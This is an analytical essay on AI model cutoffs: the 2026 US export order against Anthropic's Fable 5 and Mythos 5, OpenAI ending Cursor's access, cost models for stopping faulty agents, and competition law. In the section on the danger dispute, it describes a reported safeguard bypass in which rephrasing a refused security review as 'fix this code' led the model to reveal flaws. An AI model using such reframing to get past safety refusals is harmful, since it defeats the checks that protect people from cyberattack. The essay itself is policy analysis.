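The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the company risked criminal charges if it disobeyed. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this an unprecedented use of export controls.

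Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, explains that nationality led to the shutdown because of this rule on *deemed exports*. Blocking requests from abroad wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer working in Chicago, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

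The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Agents would have made sorting by nationality even harder, because only the customer could know which programmer maintained a purchasing agent or which manager read its reports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that the controls could apply wherever foreign staff used the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent.

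The missing nationality check may not be the whole explanation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said the order meant "we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is right, officials wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and used the export rules because they were available. A developer that knew every user's nationality might have received a different order with the same effect.

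### The dispute over the danger

Mowshowitz also quotes the fullest outside account of the bypass, by Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and was apparently the only independent expert to have read Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws and some in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its repairs into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps. An attacker could in theory compare the repaired code with the original to find the flaws.

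Officials thought this proved that hostile users could get past the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking abilities. They did not restrict other developers' models because, one official told Axios, none had reached the level of Mythos. They also distrusted Anthropic, complaining in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had earlier given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had revoked that access itself and had never refused to resolve Amazon's concern. A senior White House official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

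Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the flaws the bypass uncovered were minor and already known. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow bypass, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". When Anthropic later tested other models on Amazon's examples, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

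Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, since it published its comparisons and the government published nothing. Nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Officials could still reply that a bypass found within three days of release suggests others will follow, regardless of what this one produced. Mowshowitz considers the finding trivial but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards.

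Mowshowitz also points out that the simplest way to narrow the order would have been to leave out Mythos 5. Its users were vetted defenders who already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a trick for getting past Fable 5's was of little use to them.

### The return

The models came back in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds that the permission covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government had replaced the nationality test with a list of organisations, which Anthropic could enforce because it knew who held each account.

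The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, and customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, notifies the user, and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained of tighter limits on coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions.

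The narrowest measure came last, eighteen days after the broadest. Anthropic hadn't yet built this classifier on the evening of 12 June, so it couldn't have used it then.

### What the withdrawal did to customers and allies

Two weeks into the withdrawal, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the blackout as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). European organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to look for security holes also lost it without notice (The Next Web, 2026).

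*'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers. That is an upper limit on the number of businesses affected, since many must have been using other Claude models. None of these reports estimates the financial cost of the disruption or describes a hospital that had to cancel treatment. Opus 4.8 and rival developers' models were still running, so the typical affected business probably lost some quality and a few days of engineers' time.

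The cutoff's lasting effect may be to make the next one less effective. The security expert Alex Stamos told The Verge, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that businesses were signing backup contracts with companies outside the United States and setting up open-weight models. Those businesses will be harder to stop next time, including when their agents are at fault.

Foreign governments reacted more to their dependence on US models than to the bypass. A Euronews headline (2026) quoted the European Commission's warning that such measures "should not be discriminatory". Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance on a few models and called for diversification, according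 to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron of France used that week's G7 summit to discuss access through "trusted partners". In *Dependence Day?* (2026), a French advisory body described the ban as a step towards making cutoffs of foreign services normal.

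### When everything stops at once

Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use the rest of Anthropic's service, so the outage in part of Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 is a better guide to what happens when firms lose everything they depend on.

According to Amazon's account, two automated processes that maintain the internet address of a database service in Virginia interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other software could no longer find the database. Engineers fixed the address in under three hours, but the knock-on faults lasted until the afternoon, more than fourteen hours after the outage began. Customers of the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Britain's Lloyds Bank had trouble using them. Owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds reported that the beds had stuck at the wrong temperature or angle. CyberCube, which models cyber risk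 for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, a range wide enough to suggest that little was known about which firms depended on which services.

Servers already running in Virginia mostly kept running, which limited the damage, although customers couldn't start new ones. A developer could limit the damage from a cutoff in the same way, by letting agents finish the work they had begun.

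The recovery also went wrong. When the database came back, the system that manages Amazon's servers tried to catch up on all its delayed work at once and jammed, and engineers had to hold back new requests until it recovered. If ten thousand purchasing agents regained their model at once, they would all find items out of stock and quotes expired, and suppliers would get a day's requests in a few minutes. A developer can prevent this surge by restoring service gradually.

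### Why cutoffs spread

A developer can block one agent without blocking others only if it can tell them apart, and the way businesses buy AI hides many of the differences. If the software firm with three hundred retailers sends all their requests under one API key, revoking the key over a single faulty agent disables the buying agents of all three hundred. The firm can prevent this only by giving each retailer a separate identifier beforehand.

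A developer sees still less when it sells through a reseller, which may pass on only usage figures. If the reseller is a cloud company whose customer is a software firm that serves a retailer, even the cloud company can't see the retailer.

Many products also run on the same model, and the businesses that use them don't always know it. Greenberg Traurig told clients affected by the June order to search for *aliases*, general names that software uses instead of a specific model's name, and for fallback rules that might still send requests to Fable 5. Some integrations adopt the latest model automatically. The home-goods retailer could have approved an older model for its sixty agents and found out on 12 June that its supplier-rating tool had switched to Fable 5 three days earlier.

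A developer that can cut off one customer without affecting the others may still not know which ones to cut off. A broader cutoff requires less knowledge of the cause, so a developer in a hurry will tend to stop sound agents along with faulty ones. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the faulty agents are doing and how valuable the sound ones are.

### What a wrong stop costs

In a hypothetical case, a developer serves 10,000 purchasing agents, 50 of which are faulty. Each faulty agent does $2,000 of harm an hour, and each sound agent that stops costs its owner $30 an hour in delays and extra staff time. The developer can withdraw the model from all of them or use a filter that stops 80% of the faulty agents and 2% of the sound ones.

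| | Faulty agents stopped | Sound agents stopped | Harm prevented per hour | Cost per hour | Net per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted cutoff | 40 | 199 | $80,000 | $5,970 | $74,030 gain |
| Model-wide cutoff | 50 | 9,950 | $100,000 | $298,500 | $198,500 loss |

The model-wide cutoff is worse than doing nothing. It would break even at about 148 faulty agents, where the harm prevented equals the loss from stopping the rest. It would beat the filter only if at least about 685 agents, or nearly 7% of the total, were faulty.

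Of the 239 agents the filter blocks, 199 are sound, so about five in six of the owners affected would be right to complain. When faults are rare, even a filter that wrongly blocks only one sound agent in fifty will stop more sound agents than faulty ones. A developer that uses such a filter needs a quick way to release agents, and should first test it on recorded traffic to see how many it would block by mistake.

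The filter also takes time to write. With 400 faulty agents, doing nothing costs $800,000 an hour and withdrawing the model costs $288,000. Once the filter is ready, the faulty agents it misses and the sound ones it stops cost about $166,000. The developer should withdraw the model immediately and switch to the filter as soon as it is ready. With 50 faulty agents, it should leave the model running while it writes the filter.

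The case for a model-wide cutoff is stronger when the harm can't be undone. A supplier may take back unwanted blenders, in which case $2,000 an hour overstates the damage, but money that a trading agent loses to another firm in a completed trade is usually gone. Because the filter misses ten faulty agents, a model-wide cutoff is worth its extra cost once each of them does more than about $29,250 of harm an hour. A 1% chance every hour of an unrecoverable $3 million loss is enough, because it adds $30,000 an hour to each agent's expected harm. For an agent that helps design a pathogen, for example, the risk would outweigh any plausible cost of idle purchasing agents.

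*Correlated faults*, which strike many agents together because they share a cause, matter as much. The 50 faulty agents may only be the first to meet a new kind of supplier message that every agent on the model will misread. If there is a 10% chance that 2,000 agents will be faulty within the hour, and the number otherwise stays at 50, the expected number is 245, enough to justify a model-wide cutoff over no cutoff. If the filter recognises only the first 50 agents' messages, the model-wide cutoff also beats the filter, by roughly $197,000 an hour to $74,000.

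The costs of stopping agents are also correlated, which weakens the case for a model-wide cutoff. If only one retailer loses its agents, it can hire temporary buyers for a day. If every retailer loses its agents on the same morning, there won't be enough buyers, and suppliers' phone lines will be busy. If this doubles the cost of a stopped agent to $60 an hour, a model-wide cutoff breaks even at about 291 faulty agents.

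A developer could not fill in these numbers accurately during an incident. It sees the requests but not the harm, and only the deployers know the $30 figure, if anyone does. Deployers could report in advance roughly what an hour's stop would cost them, but each would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Narrower ways to stop

In *read-only mode*, an agent may look things up but may not order, pay or change anything. This suits the blender agent well, since it could keep watching stock and collecting quotes while a human buyer placed the orders. The developer can block the model's requests to use particular tools, but each customer names its own tools, so the developer can't be sure which ones spend money. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has an optional label for tools that only read. The tool's maker fills in the label and nobody has to check it,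 so it is good enough for a careless deployer but not for a dishonest one. Read-only mode also doesn't help when the danger is the information the model provides. It wouldn't have satisfied the officials who objected to Fable 5, because they feared what the model could reveal about software flaws.

A developer could instead refuse new tasks and let agents finish old ones. A trading agent that has bought shares could then complete its hedge. As with OpenAI's block on single conversations, this works only if the developer can recognise which requests continue an existing task. The exemption for old tasks would also need a time limit, because the blender agent's task of keeping the shelves full never ends, and the agent would otherwise go on ordering. Half an hour would be plenty for most purchases and hedges, and would let through at most three more blender orders.

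Moving everyone to an earlier model is the least disruptive choice when an update introduced the fault. Anthropic already does this for individual requests when it passes them from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check their promises to customers, data rules and testing requirements before they switched, and a business can do that in advance if it knows which model it would fall back on. An earlier model doesn't help if it has the same weakness. If Anthropic's tests were right, every customer who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June kept access to the ability the government had objected to.

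Advance notice gives deployers time to tell suppliers, assign staff or switch models, but the faulty agents keep running during that time. In the invented case with 400 faulty agents, an hour's notice costs an extra $512,000. If that notice halves the cutoff's cost to each sound agent's owner, it saves more than it costs once the cutoff lasts longer than about three and a half hours. Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for eighteen days, so a day's notice would have been worth a lot to them. But a spy or a fraudster would also use the notice to move to another model.

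Advance notice is riskier in trading. In January 2016, China introduced an automatic halt that paused its stock markets for fifteen minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who could see a halt coming sold faster to get out first. The mechanism closed the markets on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Trading agents that learned they would lose their model at noon might also rush to sell just beforehand. A developer could warn the firms' staff and keep the warning out of anything the agents read, but the developer couldn't stop the staff from selling.

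A developer can exempt critical services from a cutoff, for example through the allowlist that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, if it knows those customers by name. It knew the organisations that got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but their exemption came two weeks into the cutoff, which shows how long exemptions can take to arrange under pressure. A hospital that orders medicines through a software firm's account would be hard to exempt because its requests look like the firm's other traffic. The software firm would have to register the hospital with the developer beforehand and give it a separate key.

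An exempt agent may also be faulty. If the model has begun to repeat orders, a hospital that keeps its access may receive six deliveries of the same drug while other hospitals run short. In that case, the exemption should keep the model available but require a pharmacist to approve each order. This is slower than letting the agent order on its own, but much faster than having no system at all.

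## Will developers use the power impartially?

The same powers that let a developer exempt a hospital from a cutoff or block a faulty purchasing program also let it favor its own business. It might cut off a rival and cite safety or trust, or leave a harmful agent running because the agent's owner pays well. Cutoffs of rivals are much easier to study, because a company that loses access to a model usually complains in public, while a company that should have lost access but didn't has no reason to mention it.

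### OpenAI's break with Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code with the help of AI agents, and its users can choose among models from several companies. In August 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, finished buying Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI, which had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, gave notice that it would stop supplying models to it.

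OpenAI's stated reason, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, is that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because two of Musk's businesses had already broken them. One was Twitter, now X, which OpenAI says breached its contract after Musk took over. The other was xAI, which makes the Grok models. Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called *distillation* that OpenAI's terms forbid.

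SpaceX now owns both Cursor and the developer of Grok. Cursor handles a steady stream of answers from OpenAI's models to hard programming problems, and those answers would be useful for training Grok. But the market research firm IDC points out in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing the models.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withdraw its models from Cursor. It sells its own coding agent, Codex, and Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted Cursor in order to compete with Codex and similar products. IDC thinks the withdrawal strengthens Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. Musk also has a personal quarrel with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He sued Altman and OpenAI for $150 billion, and lost earlier in 2026 because he had filed too late. *OpenAI to cut off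 AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (Shah and Kalia) calls the decision a further escalation between the two men.

On the other hand, OpenAI gave up a lot of money by ending its partnership with Cursor. Cursor was one of its five biggest customers at the start of 2026, and by spring OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $1 billion a year, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026). OpenAI's total revenue was over $40 billion a year, according to 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026), so Cursor accounted for up to about 2.5% of it. OpenAI may recover some of that money if programmers move to Codex or buy access from OpenAI directly.

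About a million people pay for Cursor, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026). Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who is now an executive at SpaceX, said that OpenAI's models handle only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core products, replied that traffic doesn't measure revenue and asked Truell to show how he got the figure. Traffic also doesn't measure how many people are affected, since the 5% could come from a million people who each send one request in twenty to OpenAI's models or from fifty thousand who use only those models.

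OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, and said this was the longest notice its contract provided. In early September, OpenAI still described the date as a proposal on its help page and said that Cursor might end access sooner. It told users that they could keep using its models by connecting their own API key, by going through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or by installing Codex inside Cursor. But a personal key works only for chat and agents on the user's own computer, not for Cursor's background agents or automations, which run while the programmer does something else. Programmers could therefore keep using OpenAI's models at the keyboard with some loss of convenience, but would have to switch their unattended agents to another model.

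For the models Cursor already had, this doesn't look like a safety decision. OpenAI was willing to keep supplying them for two and a half months, and the workarounds would still let its answers appear in software that SpaceX owns. A personal key gives OpenAI a direct contract with each user, which could make misuse easier to trace. That would help OpenAI enforce its terms, but it has little to do with stopping a dangerous agent.

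The safety argument is stronger for future models, which OpenAI refused to supply from the day of the announcement. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). A company has good reason to be careful about who resells such a model. Overall, though, this was mainly a commercial decision by a company with real grounds for distrust.

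### Anthropic's cuts and its exception

Anthropic began refusing service to rivals before OpenAI did. State of AI compares several of Anthropic's decisions with the Cursor case. None of those decisions followed an agent's malfunction.

| Who lost access | Reason given or reported | What Anthropic stood to gain | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was trying to buy, June 2025 | It would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and computing capacity was short | Claude would not strengthen a rival's coding product | Less than five days' notice; users could connect their own keys |
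| OpenAI itself, summer 2025 | Its staff had used Claude's coding tools in breach of the terms | OpenAI would learn less from Claude | OpenAI's engineers lost a tool; its customers lost nothing |
| xAI, January 2026 | Its engineers were using Claude to help build a rival coding product | xAI would work more slowly | xAI's engineers lost Claude; other Cursor users kept it |
| Outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, 2026 | Flat-rate consumer subscriptions don't cover automated use by outside programs | Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, stayed in the subscription | Users could carry on by paying for each request |

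In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was trying to buy the company. That deal collapsed, another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored its access. Nothing suggests that either decision reflected a change in how dangerous Windsurf's agents were. If Anthropic had called the cutoff a safety measure, this sequence would have been good evidence of a pretext, but its co-founder Jared Kaplan openly gave a commercial reason.

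The dispute over OpenAI's own access was partly about safety, because developers test each other's models for dangerous behaviour and for quality. OpenAI called such testing standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. If developers could shut out rivals' safety tests, customers would have to rely more on each company's account of its own model.

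The xAI case shows that a developer can block a rival without cutting off other customers, since Anthropic found xAI's engineers among Cursor's users and blocked only them from Claude. OpenAI couldn't have done the same in August, because SpaceX owned Cursor by then and could still have seen the answers from OpenAI's models even if its engineers were blocked.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Cost is probably enough to explain Anthropic's limit on it, since an agent that runs all day can use far more computing than a flat monthly fee pays for, and the same model remained available through the ordinary API. But the limit looked like a move against a competitor, because OpenClaw's creator had gone to work for OpenAI in February 2026. It also left Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, as the only one of the two available at the subscription price.

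Within hours of OpenAI leaving Cursor, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing capacity to support Claude there. State of AI argues that Anthropic had broader grounds for leaving than OpenAI, since its terms forbid customers to build products that compete with its services, and Cursor's owner sells both a rival model and a rival coding product. But Anthropic has been buying computing capacity from SpaceX since May, and IDC concludes from the contrast with Windsurf that this relationship probably influenced the decision. Claude is also the most popular family of models in Cursor, so leaving would have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue even without the SpaceX relationship. Anthropic hasn't explained its choice. On either explanation, it treated two coding tools owned by rivals differently because of what each was worth to it.

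### Selling agents to your customers' customers

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, while it was supplying models to Cursor. By late that year Claude Code was earning more than Cursor, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, and Cursor declared a state of emergency and focused on training its own model. This happened without Anthropic cutting Cursor off, which shows that a company can lose its market to a supplier that still serves it.

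The conflict becomes more serious once the developer also decides which agents are safe enough to run. Suppose the developer behind the retailer's agents starts selling its own purchasing agent, competing with the software firm whose program three hundred retailers use. A supplier then changes its automatic replies, and both products begin to repeat orders. The developer can see inside its own product, so it repairs the fault and keeps that product running, but it suspends the other firm's program because it can't inspect it. Forty retailers ask the same day about switching to the developer's product.

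A developer's safety team could favour its own company's agent every time without acting in bad faith or thinking about market share. Engineers find it easier to fix systems they know and to block unfamiliar ones, and they will usually believe a colleague's explanation of a fault before a stranger's. A good policy has to correct for this bias even if the developer's motives are excellent.

Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". A stock exchange is closer to that, because it has rules for which firms may trade and when to suspend a share. OpenAI never promised Cursor anything similar, and Cursor could have seen that OpenAI might not be neutral from the contract, which OpenAI could cancel when Cursor changed owners. But if developers become the main halt layer for agents, other people will need them to behave much more like an exchange than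 they have promised to.

### Do paying customers get spared?

Developers may be tempted to treat large customers more leniently because suspending them loses more revenue. If Cursor was paying OpenAI $1 billion a year, suspending it for a day would have cost OpenAI about $2.7 million. If the home-goods retailer pays $5,000 a month, suspending it for a day costs the developer about $165. An engineer who is 60% sure that an agent is faulty might suspend the retailer at once but want a meeting before suspending Cursor.

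Some of that caution would be justified, because a large account usually serves many innocent users. When a million people depend on one customer, the developer ought to look harder for a narrower measure than suspending the whole account. But if it finds none and lets the fault continue, it is favouring the large customer.

The Cursor case is weak evidence about whether developers will use the power impartially. It shows that OpenAI will give up a billion-dollar customer when the customer's new owner is a competitor it distrusts. A developer might be slower to give up such a customer because its agents are harming strangers. None of the disputes with Cursor, Windsurf or OpenClaw involved a developer that knew an agent was doing damage and had to choose between stopping it and getting paid.

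Perez's incident study is the broadest evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. It found no stop in about 80% of cases. Private institutions such as the developer made 76 of the 241 stops.

Private institutions stopped harmful systems more often than any public body did, which suggests some willingness to act. But they did so in only about 6% of all the incidents, which could suggest that companies mostly ignore the harm. These figures can't show which interpretation is right.

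Collections of AI incidents depend heavily on press reports, which seldom cover a developer quietly suspending an account. If the suspension prevents the harm altogether, there may be no incident to record. Both effects make developers look less active than they are. Reporters may also cover a harm when it comes to light but not the company's fix a week later. They are more likely to cover a famous company or a shocking case, so a minor error, such as an agent ordering too much of a product, would probably be missing from the data.

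The coding is also limited because the two language models that sorted the incidents read the same reports. If an article doesn't mention a stop, both models can wrongly record that there was none. The models did come from different laboratories and work independently, which guards against the quirks of one model. Perez also fixed the protocol beforehand, which makes it harder to fit the categories to a preferred result.

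Most importantly, Perez looked for missing legal authority or technology, not unwillingness to act. To measure unwillingness, a researcher would need cases in which a company had the authority and the technology, knew about the harm and chose not to act. The researcher would also need to know what the customer paid. The category "private institutions" is also too broad for this, since the developer's motives differ from those of a business that stops its own agent.

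People also fail to use a stop for reasons unrelated to money. Perez recounts how a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. The man died ten days later. An on-call engineer at a developer may hesitate in the same way, unsure whether the alarm is real and whether the decision belongs to someone else.

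There is a good theoretical reason to expect developers to spare large customers, but no good measurement of how often they do. The best reason to worry is that hardly anyone outside the companies can find out.

### What contracts and competition law allow

Contracts give developers plenty of room to drop a rival. OpenAI's custom agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and OpenAI did so without having to prove that SpaceX had done anything wrong with Cursor. Anthropic's standard contract also allows termination without cause on thirty days' notice.

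A developer therefore rarely needs a safety pretext to end a relationship, but citing safety lets it act faster. A commercial termination usually comes with notice, whereas both companies can suspend service for security reasons with little or none. Losing access to its model immediately would hurt a rival that is about to launch a product much more than losing it in thirty days.

Large customers also get different contracts from small ones. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom agreements with large partners. A customer of Cursor's size can negotiate how much notice it gets, while a retailer on standard terms has to accept the notice those terms provide. The users of a product like Cursor have no say in the contract, although it determines which models they can use. State of AI advises businesses to ask their software suppliers who can cancel the model contract after a takeover, how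 much notice that contract provides, and which models it guarantees. The retailer could ask the same questions of any firm that sells it a purchasing program, and it should also ask about emergency suspensions.

Competition law mostly doesn't fill the gap, because it generally leaves companies free to choose their customers. The main exception is for companies with great market power.

In the European Union, the rules on refusing to supply apply to a *dominant* company, meaning one that can largely ignore its competitors and customers. EU courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50% or more. In 1974 the EU's highest court ruled against Commercial Solvents, a dominant supplier of a raw chemical, which had stopped selling to an Italian drug maker because it wanted to make the drug itself. A model developer that cuts off a coding tool to help its own would be acting much like Commercial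 Solvents.

The court later made such cases harder to win. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery service. The court held that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, had no objective justification, and concerned a service the newspaper couldn't do without. Cursor would have trouble meeting that test, because it still offers Claude, Gemini and Grok, and Truell said that OpenAI's models handle only a twentieth of the traffic.

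In February 2025 the court relaxed the test for some digital platforms. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, refusing access can be abusive even if the app could survive without access. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Developers also build model APIs for others to use, so this ruling may apply to those APIs more readily than *Bronner* does. If so, a dominant developer that dropped a rival would have to show that the danger was real, which is roughly the standard an impartial halt layer should have to meet. But the rival would first have to prove dominance, which is hard while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers.

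American law is more favourable to the developer. A company may generally refuse to deal with whomever it likes, and the Sherman Act limits that freedom mainly for a firm with monopoly power or close to getting it. The best-known exception is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Aspen Skiing*. A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen had sold a joint lift ticket with the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The court upheld the verdict against the company, partly because it had given up profitable sales with no good business reason. In 2004 the court described the case as close to the limit of what the law forbids.

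In public debate, OpenAI's willingness to lose a billion dollars a year suggests that it was sincere about trust. In an American court, a rival could cite *Aspen Skiing* to argue that a company gives up that much money only if it expects to gain more by weakening a competitor. OpenAI would reply that Musk's companies had broken its terms before, which is a sensible business reason, and that it is nowhere near a monopoly. It would probably win on either point.

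Other rules offer little help. The EU's rules on switching cloud services protect a customer that wants to leave its provider, but Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they don't protect a customer whose provider stops serving it. Competition cases also take years, so even a retailer with a perfect claim would have found another way to restock its shelves long before a judgment.

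### Keeping safety decisions apart from business ones

The most useful reform would be to make developers declare whether each cutoff is a commercial decision or a safety measure, and hold them to that choice. A developer could end a contract for any lawful commercial reason, but it would have to say so and give the notice it had promised. It could call a cutoff a safety measure, and act without notice, only if it could point to something an agent did or was about to do, would treat any other customer's agent or its own company's the same way, and would restore service once the customer fixed the problem.

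Under these rules, a change of owner would never be enough to justify a halt on safety grounds. Windsurf's loss of Claude and the end of Cursor's existing supply would both count as commercial. OpenAI's refusal to supply Astra is harder to classify, because Cursor didn't have the model, so nobody could point to an agent's conduct with it. The developer should be able to set conditions for access to an unusually dangerous model, but it should write them down so that a buyer can try to meet them. For example, SpaceX could satisfy a condition that it let an outside firm audit how it stores the model's answers. It could not satisfy a condition that it not belong to Elon Musk, although OpenAI would be free to give his ownership as a commercial reason.

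Separate labels work better if different people apply them. When the New York Stock Exchange became part of a for-profit company in 2006, it moved its regulatory work into a separate non-profit subsidiary because it was now supervising firms whose business it wanted. A developer could likewise give the power to order safety cutoffs to a team whose pay doesn't depend on sales and which doesn't see what each customer spends. This would reduce the commercial pressure but not remove it, because the team would still work for the developer. It would also need to know how many people a cutoff would affect, and could guess that an account with a million users pays well.

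Published criteria would let outsiders check whether the team had been consistent. A developer could state, for example, that it will suspend any purchasing agent that repeats an order more than five times after a warning, whoever owns it. But fraudsters would then set their agents to stay within that limit. For deliberate abuse, a developer should therefore publish the kinds of conduct that lead to a cutoff and the conditions for restoring service, but keep the exact thresholds private. It can publish the thresholds for accidental faults, since the agent's owner isn't trying to avoid detection.

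The length of notice should depend on why the developer is cutting off access. Windsurf's users had less than five days to adjust and Cursor's were to have 76, though neither case was an emergency. A developer that ends access for commercial reasons should give customers enough time to test another model, which might take a month for the retailer's sixty agents. In an emergency, the developer would act first and send its reasons soon afterwards, perhaps within a day. A written reason is useful even when it comes late, because the developer can't easily change it once the customer has found evidence against it.

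Appeals at OpenAI and Anthropic currently go to the company that made the decision. The EU's Digital Services Act sets out a better process, though it was written for online platforms, not AI model providers. It requires platforms to explain a suspension, to handle complaints without relying only on automation, and to engage in good faith if the user takes the dispute to a certified outside body. That body's decision isn't binding, but a developer that kept ignoring such decisions would have to explain why. For agents, the outside reviewer would have to be quick, because a ruling that took six weeks rather than 48 hours would come too late to help the retailer. People who use a product built on the model should also be able to appeal, because the product's owner may have reasons not to appeal.

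A customer that loses its model can appeal, but nobody appeals when the developer leaves a harmful agent running. The supplier that receives the duplicate orders may not know which developer's model is behind them. A system built only on appeals would push developers toward leniency, because every cutoff could lead to a complaint and a failure to act rarely would.

To correct this, an outside reviewer has to look at cases in which the developer did nothing. The reviewer could draw a random sample of serious alerts each quarter, with customers' names removed, and check what the staff did about them. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence required for a stop, which would allow such a review without the company's permission. Reviewers currently have little law to judge a decision against. Perez examined forty AI governance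 instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully explains when a system may start again.

Outside reviewers would see confidential messages and trade secrets, and competitors would want to influence who was chosen. Reviewers would also cost money, which a developer with billions in revenue can afford more easily than a small one. A reasonable compromise is to require outside review only of developers whose models run a large share of commercial agents, since their mistakes and favouritism affect the most people.

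### What would show bias

A reviewer with access to a developer's records could start by comparing how quickly it stopped agents with similar faults. Suppose staff confirmed two hundred cases in which an agent was repeating payments, half of them at large customers and half at small ones. If the developer stopped the small customers' agents after a median of two hours and the large customers' after nine, it would need to explain the difference. It might have spent the extra seven hours building a filter that spared thousands of innocent users. Records showing that it limited the faulty agents and drafted the filter during that time would support this explanation, but an email from the sales team asking everyone to wait would not.

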